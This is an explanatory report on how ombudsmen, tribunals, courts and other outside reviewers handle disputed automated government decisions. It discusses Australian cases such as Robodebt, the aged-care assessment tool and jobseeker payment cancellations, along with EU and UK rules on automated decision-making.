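# Independent review of disputed automated decisions: powers, access to evidence and binding force

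## What an independent review body is and what it can do

An independent review body is a person or panel with authority to examine a disputed automated decision from outside the organisation responsible for it. That organisation, the deciding body, may be an agency, a company or a military command. An automated decision is an outcome that a computer system produced or largely shaped, such as a welfare debt, a level of home care, a closed account, a car's failure to brake or the choice of a military target. Ombudsmen, tribunals and courts were reviewing the work of human officials long before computers took over any of it. They differ in who can bring a case, how much evidence the reviewer can see and whether the result is binding.

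### One disputed decision and the routes open

Australian aged care shows most of the difficulties of reviewing automated decisions. Since November 2025, assessors have entered an older person's details into an application called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Algorithms turn the entries into a funding classification and, for care at home, a priority category. The assessor cannot change the result. SBS News reported in *Never seen anything so complicated* that John Wilson, a 91-year-old diagnosed with sepsis, received a low priority rating and died before any government money for his care arrived. His daughter, who had worked in intensive care for 28 years, found the system harder to deal with than anything she had met there. A reviewer would have to find out whether the rating was wrong.

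Alshehri (2026), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice*, names four routes for challenging a British public body, and Australians have the same four. The most immediate is internal review, in which the deciding body's own staff reconsider the case. Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for such reviews had risen nearly sixfold. But if staff may correct only the answers entered into the tool, and not the resulting classification, internal review does little for a person whose answers were already correct.

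A tribunal hearing an appeal usually conducts a merits review, in which it works out what the correct or preferable decision is. It can set the old decision aside (cancel it), substitute its own, or remit the matter (send it back to the original body to decide again). A court on judicial review rules only on whether the decision was lawful, and usually cannot replace it.

The Australian tool shows why that difference matters. Current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, so a classification could be lawful but clinically wrong, and a court that can review only lawfulness might find nothing to correct. A tribunal can go further, but only as far as its statute allows, and when it remakes an official's decision, it is usually bound by the same limits as the official.

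The remaining route is a complaint to an ombudsman, an official who investigates bad administration and reports on it. Many ombudsmen can also investigate without a complaint, which is called an own-motion investigation. This suits systemic faults, which are errors in the rules, data or software that affect many decisions at once. In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the aged-care tool, which the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The findings came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably, and called for legislation letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate.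 The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

It was free to do so, because the Ombudsman had made a recommendation, which the deciding body may decline (in some schemes only if it publishes its reasons). The deciding body must by law carry out a binding ruling unless a higher authority overturns it. The Ombudsman also did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or how often people got a wrong one, and this limit would matter more to a family like Wilson's.

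### Automated decisions and decision support

In this report, an automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person or target with no meaningful human judgement in the individual case. The aged-care classification fits this definition because, although a trained assessor carries out the assessment, the assessor's judgement cannot affect the result. In decision support, the system ranks or recommends and a person formally decides. A caseworker who sees a risk score and then signs a refusal is using decision support, at least on paper. If the caseworker signs every refusal that the score suggests, that label starts to look doubtful. A good deal of law now depends on whether a decision is classed as automated or as decision support.

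### Which uses count as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by what they are for. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product-safety law already covers (Annex I). Or it can be high-risk because of its intended use. The AI Act's *Annex III* lists those uses under eight headings:

- biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
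- critical infrastructure
- education, including admissions and the marking of students' work
- employment, from filtering job applications to allocating tasks and dismissing staff
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The fifth heading covers most of the welfare cases. It includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits and healthcare, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems used for credit scoring (except those that detect financial fraud), for pricing life and health insurance, and for triaging emergency calls.

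The list includes decision support. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and then makes a recommendation. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. A fixed formula that officials wrote and a computer applies may not meet that definition, even though it can raise a debt against thousands of people. The Act does not cover military systems.

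The main duties on high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. About three weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system already in service before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

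### The human review that law already requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the oldest of the current rules. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, as the automatic refusal of an online credit application does. Organisations may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

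European data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when the bank or landlord receiving it "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025 the same court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. It also ruled that an organisation relying on a trade secret must put that claim to the competent authority or a court instead of refusing to answer.

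Britain inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally take significant decisions by automated means alone if they provide four safeguards. They must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller" (the organisation responsible for the data), and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data such as health records. The change is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so anyone disputing a decision made in January 2026 must argue under the old rule.

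All of this applies only if a decision is solely automated, which means "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act gives no fuller definition, but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. Much less human involvement is needed to take a decision by the intelligence services outside the safeguards, which cover only "entirely automated" processing. A process is not entirely automated if it includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, and the wording does not require anyone to use that opportunity.

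Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decision support. A person can demand an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them based on output from a system listed in Annex III (except critical infrastructure systems) and they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not entitle the person to have the decision reconsidered.

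The start date of this right is less clear than it looks. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change that date. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an organisation that receives a request today can argue that it legally has no high-risk system to explain. The exemption for older systems is also worded to cover the whole regulation, so read literally, it would exempt them from Article 86 too.

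An explanation may also do little for a person who wants a decision undone. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate recourse, which is about getting a better decision next time, from contestability, which is about having a past decision revoked. They examine a popular kind of explanation that gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, for example that the bank would have approved the loan had income been $5,000 higher. This is good advice for the next application but a poor way to discover that the data or the computation was faulty, and Huang and Grote point out that the burden of finding the error falls on the person who received the decision. That burden seems to me the best practical reason for having an outside reviewer who can look at the records.

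The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, gives the fullest rights of the group. These rights apply to any decision "taken or supported" by an automated system. A courier or driver can ask for an explanation, talk to a contact person with the authority to clarify the reasons, and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and must change or drop the system if necessary to prevent a repeat. Only a human may suspend or close an account. The people who oversee the system for the platform must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Progress had been slow as of August,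 according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026), and the Czech government expected its own key provisions to start only in January 2027.

### Where these rights stop

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that, under British law, human review helps determine whether a decision was solely automated and is also one of the safeguards an organisation must offer if it was. An organisation that involves a person early enough, and lets that person do something meaningful, therefore does not owe those safeguards.

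Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that the British safeguards therefore do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Suppose a system flags a claimant as a probable fraud, and an official reads the file with that flag at the top and stops the payments. If the official's reading counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant has no right under these provisions to have another person review the decision, even though the flag may have determined it. Other law still applies, including ordinary rights of appeal and officials' common-law duty to inquire before they decide. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling narrows the gap because a score that carries enough weight can itself count as a decision. Article 86 and the Platform Work Directive also cover decisions with human involvement, but Article 86 provides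 only a right to an explanation and the Directive protects only platform workers.

Regulators and courts can enforce these rights, but even at their strongest, the person who reviews the decision works for the organisation that made it.

### Six kinds of outside reviewer

The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of reviewer. Individual statutes depart from it, sometimes a long way.

| Reviewer | Who can start a case | What the reviewer can see | What the conclusion does |
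|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | The person affected; often the ombudsman, on its own motion | The deciding body's files and staff, often with power to compel both | Recommends; the deciding body may decline |
| Tribunal | The person affected, where a statute gives a right of appeal | The documents behind the decision, plus new evidence from either side | Binds; the tribunal can set aside, substitute or remit |
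| Court or regulator | Court: a person with a sufficient legal interest. Regulator: a complainant or the regulator itself | Court: the parties' evidence and any disclosure it orders. Regulator: whatever its inspection powers reach | Court: cancels an unlawful decision and usually remits it. Regulator: can order changes and often fine |
| Partial-power board | The person affected, sometimes the deciding body | Mostly what the deciding body agreed, or must by its rules, to hand over | Binds one side, or on one part of the dispute; the rest is advice |
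| Accident investigator | The investigator, after an accident of a kind within its remit | Wreckage, recorded data, software records and witnesses | Explains the cause and recommends safety changes; does not settle liability |
| Military inquiry | Usually the command or the defence ministry | Classified intelligence, logs and personnel, as far as its terms of reference allow | Reports to the command, which decides on discipline, changes and publication |

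A reviewer may learn less than the legal powers in the third column suggest. To reconstruct how a decision was made, a reviewer needs forensic access to the records, software, data and people involved. A tribunal may be entitled to a record that nobody kept, or receive one that none of its members can interpret. Alshehri examined documents from British review institutions and identified three kinds of obstacle to reviewing automated decisions: a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation, and a lack of expertise within the review bodies. More power to compel documents would help with the lack of transparency but not the lack of expertise.

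## The case for advisory review by an ombudsman

Supporters of advisory review see the ombudsman's lack of power to give orders as a strength. They argue that an agency facing no order or bill for damages has less reason to be defensive, so its staff can explain more freely how a mistake happened. An ombudsman can already compel documents and collect evidence that the complainant could never get. An ombudsman can also open an investigation without a complaint, criticise treatment that was lawful but unfair, and examine a whole system where a court would usually examine one decision. Complaining is free and doesn't require a lawyer.

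Automation strengthens the case for letting an ombudsman investigate without a complaint. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in welcoming the aged-care investigation, pointed out that automated tools can produce unfair outcomes that people find difficult to identify or challenge. Someone who receives a low care rating cannot know whether many others received one for the same bad reason.

### How the powers work

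The Commonwealth Ombudsman oversees Australia's federal agencies under the Ombudsman Act 1976. The office also acts as ombudsman for the defence force, private health insurance and overseas students, according to its 2023–24 annual report.

An investigation starts with a complaint or on the Ombudsman's own initiative. Staff send the agency questions and requests for information under section 8 of the Act. If the agency will not cooperate, the Ombudsman can require documents and answers by formal notice. barnoldlaw (2021), a legal blog, reproduces the office's account of sending section 8 questions and requests to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The office based its analysis in that case on material the agency supplied, and an office that works this way will mostly find what officials wrote down.

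The agency may then see a draft. In 2025 Services Australia received one on 30 June and had three weeks to comment.

In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, explains his powers under section 15 at the end of the process. When he considers that an agency acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly, he can make recommendations and ask the agency to tell him by a set date what it intends to do. If the reply is inadequate, he can take the matter to the prime minister and then to Parliament. None of these steps changes the original decision, so a cancelled payment stays cancelled until the agency restores it or a tribunal or court intervenes.

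### The visa case

*What if the computer is wrong?* describes a man it calls Mr D, who was living in Australia with his wife and two children. The Department of Home Affairs refused him a protection visa, which is for people seeking asylum. He appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose General Division set the refusal aside and sent his application back to the department. Three months later another division, dealing with his wife's case, noted that it had no jurisdiction over his because the General Division had already decided it.

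Home Affairs recorded that second ruling as "no jurisdiction" and left out the reason. Its computer system applied a rule meant for people who had never made a proper appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let Mr D stay while he waited. His employer suspended him, and the family lost its only income for more than two months.

His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told him to apply again. It refused his first application on the false ground that he had no undecided protection claim. It refused the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, which was still in place only because the department had not checked its own records. The third application succeeded. Meanwhile, the department had answered his complaints by telling him that it could not review a decision once made and that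 he should stop sending new complaints.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after Mr D complained. The office traced how the Department of Home Affairs had recorded each tribunal ruling and asked whether it had considered compensating the family. The department replied that Mr D had not applied under its compensation scheme, which it had never mentioned to him. Anderson, the Ombudsman, found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The refusal of the middle application shows why the wider test is useful. Although the stated reason was accurate, he found the refusal unreasonable because the department held everything it needed to discover its own error.

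He recommended two apologies, information about compensation, a quick answer if Mr D claimed it, a review of how staff record tribunal rulings, and a review of why the correction took so long and whether the automated process had enough safeguards. Home Affairs agreed to all six recommendations. On the last, however, it promised in its written response only to review the action it took after the error, and did not mention safeguards. The department would also still decide the amount of any compensation, and the report came out almost two years after the cancellation.

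That result is modest, but the case supports the advisory model in one respect. Mr D had already won a binding tribunal ruling, but it did not protect him from how the department's staff and software then handled it. The Ombudsman was able to investigate that handling.

### The jobseeker payments

A single complaint would have been a slow way to find the fault in the Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's system of penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or other required tasks. Jobseekers get demerit points for missed tasks, and those with enough points enter a "Penalty Zone". A third failure there can cost them four weeks of payments, after which they must reapply.

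Until April 2022 the law required an official who found no reasonable excuse for that failure to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response. It might not be if, for instance, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

Nobody changed the computer system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how it cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. An official had looked at each case, but had answered only the old question of whether there was such an excuse. The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 people had payments cancelled under a different provision after the department had paused the first kind,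 and Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* gives the combined figure of 1,009.

The Ombudsman opened this investigation on his own motion. His office questioned Services Australia and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, and read their emails and planning papers. In April 2021 Services Australia had asked DEWR what removing "must" would do and said it was "critically important" that they meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, which they said was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

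A judge deciding whether one cancellation was lawful would need the statute and a record of what the official considered. The misunderstanding between two teams would have little bearing on that decision, but it matters a great deal for preventing another such error. This is probably the best argument for an investigator who can examine a whole system.

The office also traced how DEWR responded once it knew of the problem. Outside lawyers raised it in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR had draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. The Ombudsman considered that DEWR had chosen during those months to leave the risk with jobseekers rather than bear it itself. He also found that DEWR's secretary, the department's top official, had still not issued digital protections that the 2022 law required.

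DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. DEWR was reviewing each cancellation, and compensation payments had begun. The Ombudsman issued a further report in December, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted that report's recommendations to the department.

Accepting some of these recommendations required little change. The first was that the secretary should not restart the cancellations until she had fixed the errors, and she had already paused them 13 months before. The next was that she should issue the digital protections, which an Act of Parliament already required. If an agency head has gone three years without doing what a statute requires, advice to obey it adds only publicity. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body that had taken its own concerns to the Ombudsman,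 wanted much more. Its *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025) called for the government to stop using the whole framework against people on income support.

The evidence is also mixed on whether a reviewer without coercive remedies gets franker cooperation. DEWR's written answers were candid about its confusion, probably more so than a defendant's would be. But DEWR first briefed the ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, almost five months after pausing the cancellations and one day before it published data that disclosed the problem. Anderson said DEWR should have come to him in July.

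### The aged-care tool

The Integrated Assessment Tool was a harder subject to investigate, because the complaint was partly that the law itself had removed human judgement. The investigation's scope was in doubt from the start. In mid-April, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was examining complaints about the tool but had not opened a direct investigation of the algorithm. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, welcomed the inquiry but warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that a focus on complaints could miss the central issue.

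The report of 26 October did deal with the system as a whole. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produce a result, and said that unless this information improved, the tool was a "technological black box". He also found that the health department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme. Under one, agencies would explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a route to review, and publish their algorithms and the rules behind them. Under the other, an oversight body would keep watch on such decisions and audit them.

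On 6 October, 20 days before the report came out, the department published information about its classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

The department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence, and the national auditor, ANAO, describes it as a rules-based algorithm in *Aged care single assessment system*. That distinction could matter a great deal under a law like the EU's AI Act. An ombudsman can ignore it, because an ombudsman examines whether officials administered the system reasonably.

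#### What the testing covered

In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Other evidence supports him. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, includes a review of the trial data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The trial collected data for building a classification system, and Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding assessments without setting the funding directly. It considered the department's option of keeping a human in charge of the final decision important, and said that whether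 the system could do without one was outside the review's scope.

By the time the tool went live, assessors were no longer allowed to correct its results for continuing home support. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result. The department's papers show that a new edition of the assessment manual, issued for the launch on 1 November, limited overrides to residential care and short-term care, such as end-of-life support, and ruled out using them to change someone's continuing level of home support. This also helps to explain how officials could point to 22,000 trials while Liao reported evidence to the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm before launch. Officials had tried out the questions, but had not tested the results the algorithm would give when nobody could correct them.

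The Ombudsman did not test those answers either. To find out how often they are clinically wrong, clinicians would have to assess a sample of people themselves and compare their findings with the tool's output. An ombudsman could commission such a study, but reading files and questioning officials cannot replace it.

The department only "noted" his main recommendation, a legal power for officials to override the result. From January 2027, the government expects to offer a review route for exceptional circumstances. It has also promised an independent examination of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, and is due to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

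### How often reviews changed the result

The nearest thing to an error rate comes from the department's internal reviews. The department received 989 review requests, all in the five months from 1 November 2025, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by David Batt, a federal MP who supports an override. The old assessment system drew 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Requests therefore rose from about 14 a month to roughly 198, a much steeper increase than the totals suggest.

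By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the requests. Liao gives outcomes for 541 of them and does not account for the other 65.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed (varied or set aside) | 132 | 24% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers ruled on the substance of only 224 cases and changed 132 of them, or 59%. A critic of the tool can cite that figure, while a defender can say that reviews changed 24% of results. The 59% figure is the better guide to what happened when a reviewer considered the decision, but it is uncertain because 65 cases are missing. The share would fall to 46% if those cases were all affirmed and rise to 68% if the department changed them all.

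Neither percentage measures how often the tool is wrong. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and those who withdrew may have obtained a fresh assessment or given up. Reviewers may also have thought that some of the 92 classifications they affirmed were too low. Many of the 132 changes were probably corrections to the answers entered, and a reviewer who found the answers already right might have had to affirm the classification. Even so, a department whose own staff changed more than half of the decisions they ruled on had good reason to check on people who never asked for a review.

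### When the agency declines

The main objection to advisory review is that an agency can reject the advice that would cost it most, as the aged-care response illustrates. Outright refusals are rare. *Actions Speak*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up of its own recommendations, found that agencies had accepted 69 out of 75, accepted five in part or in principle and rejected one. But a staff training course counts the same as a change in the law in those figures. Home Affairs could carry out most of what Anderson asked for by writing letters and reviewing its procedures, whereas an override might raise the cost of home care for years.

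Defenders of advisory review answer that publicity and parliamentary pressure can make up for its lack of binding force. The aged-care dispute is a good test because the Senate took up the change that the Ombudsman later recommended. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the result was wrong.

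The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor Party against. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, changed course the same morning and promised legislation of his own. He had claimed that the bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times, figures that Egan called unsubstantiated. Under his plan, the official who finalises an assessment could refer a case to the secretary of the health department, who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to help only a "small number of people". Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the plan.

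A parliamentary defeat moved a government that had resisted for months. The Ombudsman's advice explains little of that change, because the vote came almost four months before his report. His open investigation may have added to the pressure, but so did families, assessors, the press and an open letter from 21 federal politicians. When he recommended a full override, the department pointed to the narrower process already on the way. He more likely influenced the release of the algorithm's details three weeks before publication, though the timing only suggests this. If the department had seen a draft by then, as Services Australia had at a similar stage in 2025, it had a reason to act before the criticism became public.

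Publicity also favours some people over others. Aged care affects families in every electorate, and Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) shows the party using a television investigation in August to renew its attack on the government. It is hard to imagine a similar campaign for Mr D, or for 964 unemployed people who had missed appointments. They got apologies or compensation payments partly because putting things right was cheap, and they would have had few allies in parliament if it had been expensive.

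The cause is popular, but the bill still has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. According to a Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the government is blocking it there. Other official bodies have continued to criticise the tool. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the settings that were too often speeding up older people's decline. In late November, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a Senate committee's interim report had called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. If the route due in January follows Rae's outline instead, the head of the department that runs the tool will decide whether its result should stand.

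## The case for binding review by a tribunal

Someone who has wrongly lost a payment needs the money back, often within weeks. A tribunal can change the agency's decision, while an ombudsman can only tell the agency that it was wrong. The health department merely "noted" the Ombudsman's advice on its aged-care tool, which an agency cannot do with a tribunal's ruling. Supporters of binding review also value the procedure, because an applicant sees the agency's papers, answers them and gives evidence, and the tribunal has to explain its ruling. A complainant sees little of an ombudsman's investigation.

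Australia has had a general tribunal of this kind since 1976. One of its members identified the central legal flaw in Robodebt, an automated debt scheme, more than two and a half years before the government stopped relying on the scheme's method. Supporters of tribunals have to explain why this early, correct ruling changed so little.

### How merits review works

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) did this work until October 2024, when the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it and took over its active cases, as the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) explains in *Introducing new Administrative Review Tribunal*. The NDIS pays for disability support and is a growing source of the tribunal's cases.

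A person usually has to ask the agency for an internal review before appealing to a tribunal. In disability cases, the Administrative Review Tribunal may be able to hear the case if that review is still unfinished after 90 days, which makes it harder for the agency to block an appeal by failing to answer.

Once a case begins, the agency normally has 28 days to hand over its reasons and every relevant document it holds. The tribunal can summon witnesses and require further documents. The agency must use its best endeavours to help the tribunal reach the right result, so it should disclose papers that hurt its case. Many disputes settle before a hearing. At a hearing, the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and the applicant can present material that the original official never saw, such as a new medical report or recovered payslips.

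The tribunal then decides afresh on all the evidence now before it, and does not have to find that the official made a mistake. It can substitute its own decision and grant the payment outright, or remit the old one, which returns the person to the same staff and software. Mr D, the asylum seeker whose bridging visa a computer cancelled, had won a remittal. Either side can appeal to the Federal Court, but only on a question of law.

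Automating a decision need not prevent a tribunal from reviewing it. Australian social security law, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats each one as if the head had made it. The tribunal can therefore review it like any other decision.

In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), 76% more than the year before. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reported that the agency's decision changed in 73% of those cases. This suggests that most of those who appealed had something to gain, although the figure probably includes many settlements and, like the aged-care review figures, does not measure how often the agency is wrong.

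Tribunals may struggle to keep up with the number of cases. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A systemic fault in an agency's software could add thousands of near-identical cases, each needing its own decision.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Department of Human Services, then responsible for benefit payments, tested in 2015 and expanded nationally in 2016. Its computers compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match, the department asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. When people did not reply, or could not find their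 payslips, the software spread the tax-office figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from that average. The department could legally get payroll records from employers, but it saved money by leaving that work to the people it contacted.

A simplified example shows what was wrong with this. Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, at A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. Averaging turns the A$13,000 into A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If people on benefit may earn A$150 a fortnight freely (the free area) and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that (the taper), the calculation runs as follows:

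| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income above the free area | A$0 | A$350 |
| Benefit reduction per fortnight | A$0 | A$175 |
| Supposed debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,275 |

The person owes nothing but gets a bill for A$2,275. The department could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the bill to A$2,502.50. Averaging is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits seldom do.

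#### What the tribunal ruled

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving AAT member, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt of this kind, because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight and an annual average did not show that. He also held that the department had to prove the debt, so the person did not have to disprove it with old payslips. Carney set the decision aside and sent the case back for the department to work from actual fortnightly earnings. He ruled the same way in other cases that year, and other members also rejected debts based on averages. The government did not reappoint him when his term ended in September 2017, though the timing alone does not establish a connection.

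The department could have appealed to the AAT's second tier, which published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court. Instead, it dealt with the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The AAT did not generally publish first-tier rulings like Carney's, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn that a tribunal had rejected it.

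A department confident of its method would have had good reason to appeal, because a win would have protected the whole scheme. The royal commission later found evidence that officials had grounds for doubt. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had questioned the legality of averaging. In August 2018, a law firm told the department much the same in a draft advice, which the department never had finalised. Advisory review did no better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised how the scheme treated people but did not call it unlawful, and the royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

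#### What ended it

Two women then went to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department wiped Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued in early 2019, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato brought the second case. The department had claimed A$2,754 from her and taken her tax refund. When it obtained figures for her actual earnings, it found she owed A$1.48.

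In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt. The department stopped relying on it in November, and days later the court declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent. In June 2021 the same court approved a class action settlement. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million.

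Amato's order, like Carney's rulings, formally settled only one person's case. But it was public and came from a court, so the government could not treat its ruling on the law as one tribunal member's opinion. The class action also made it expensive to keep collecting the debts. The tribunal had been right about the law, but the department had been free to apply its answer only to the people who asked for review. Most never asked, and many paid because the letter came from the government and seemed to rest on tax records.

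#### What the royal commission recommended

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission, which reported in July 2023. She recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, provide a route to review, and publish the rules behind automated decisions. She also proposed an auditing body to examine how systems worked technically and whether they were fair, free of bias and usable.

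Other recommendations addressed the problem that tribunal rulings had gone unnoticed outside the individual cases they decided. Holmes wanted the tribunal to publish first-instance social security decisions that reached significant legal conclusions, and departments to have a system for identifying rulings with wider consequences. She also wanted to restore the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that had overseen the whole review system until the government stopped funding it.

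The law that created the new tribunal restored the council and set up a panel for cases that raise issues of wider significance. The tribunal's other members must take account of that panel's guidance decisions. The president must tell ministers about systemic problems found in reviews. These changes would make a ruling like Carney's much harder to overlook, but they do not oblige an agency to reopen the cases of people who never applied for review.

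### Computer-generated disability plans

In Robodebt, the tribunal could at least correct the debt it was reviewing. The NDIA's plans for disability funding raised doubts about whether the tribunal would keep even that power to correct individual decisions.

The tribunal can currently rewrite a participant's support plan directly. Under the new method, an NDIA assessor will interview the participant and record the answers in a modified version of I-CAN, a questionnaire for measuring support needs. Software will turn the results into a budget. Lyons obtained details of a November 2025 staff briefing at which a director said that this budget was "not a recommendation". The official who approves the plan could accept the assessment or ask for a replacement, but could not alter the amount.

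A senior manager told the same briefing that the tribunal would have no power to alter the plan either. According to the agency's legal advice, a tribunal that found an assessment inaccurate could order another one, which the agency's own staff would have to carry out. DARU's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* sets out disability organisations' objections to a tribunal that could not vary a plan. Georgia van Toorn, a political sociologist at UNSW Sydney, predicted another Robodebt in comments released through Medianet (2025).

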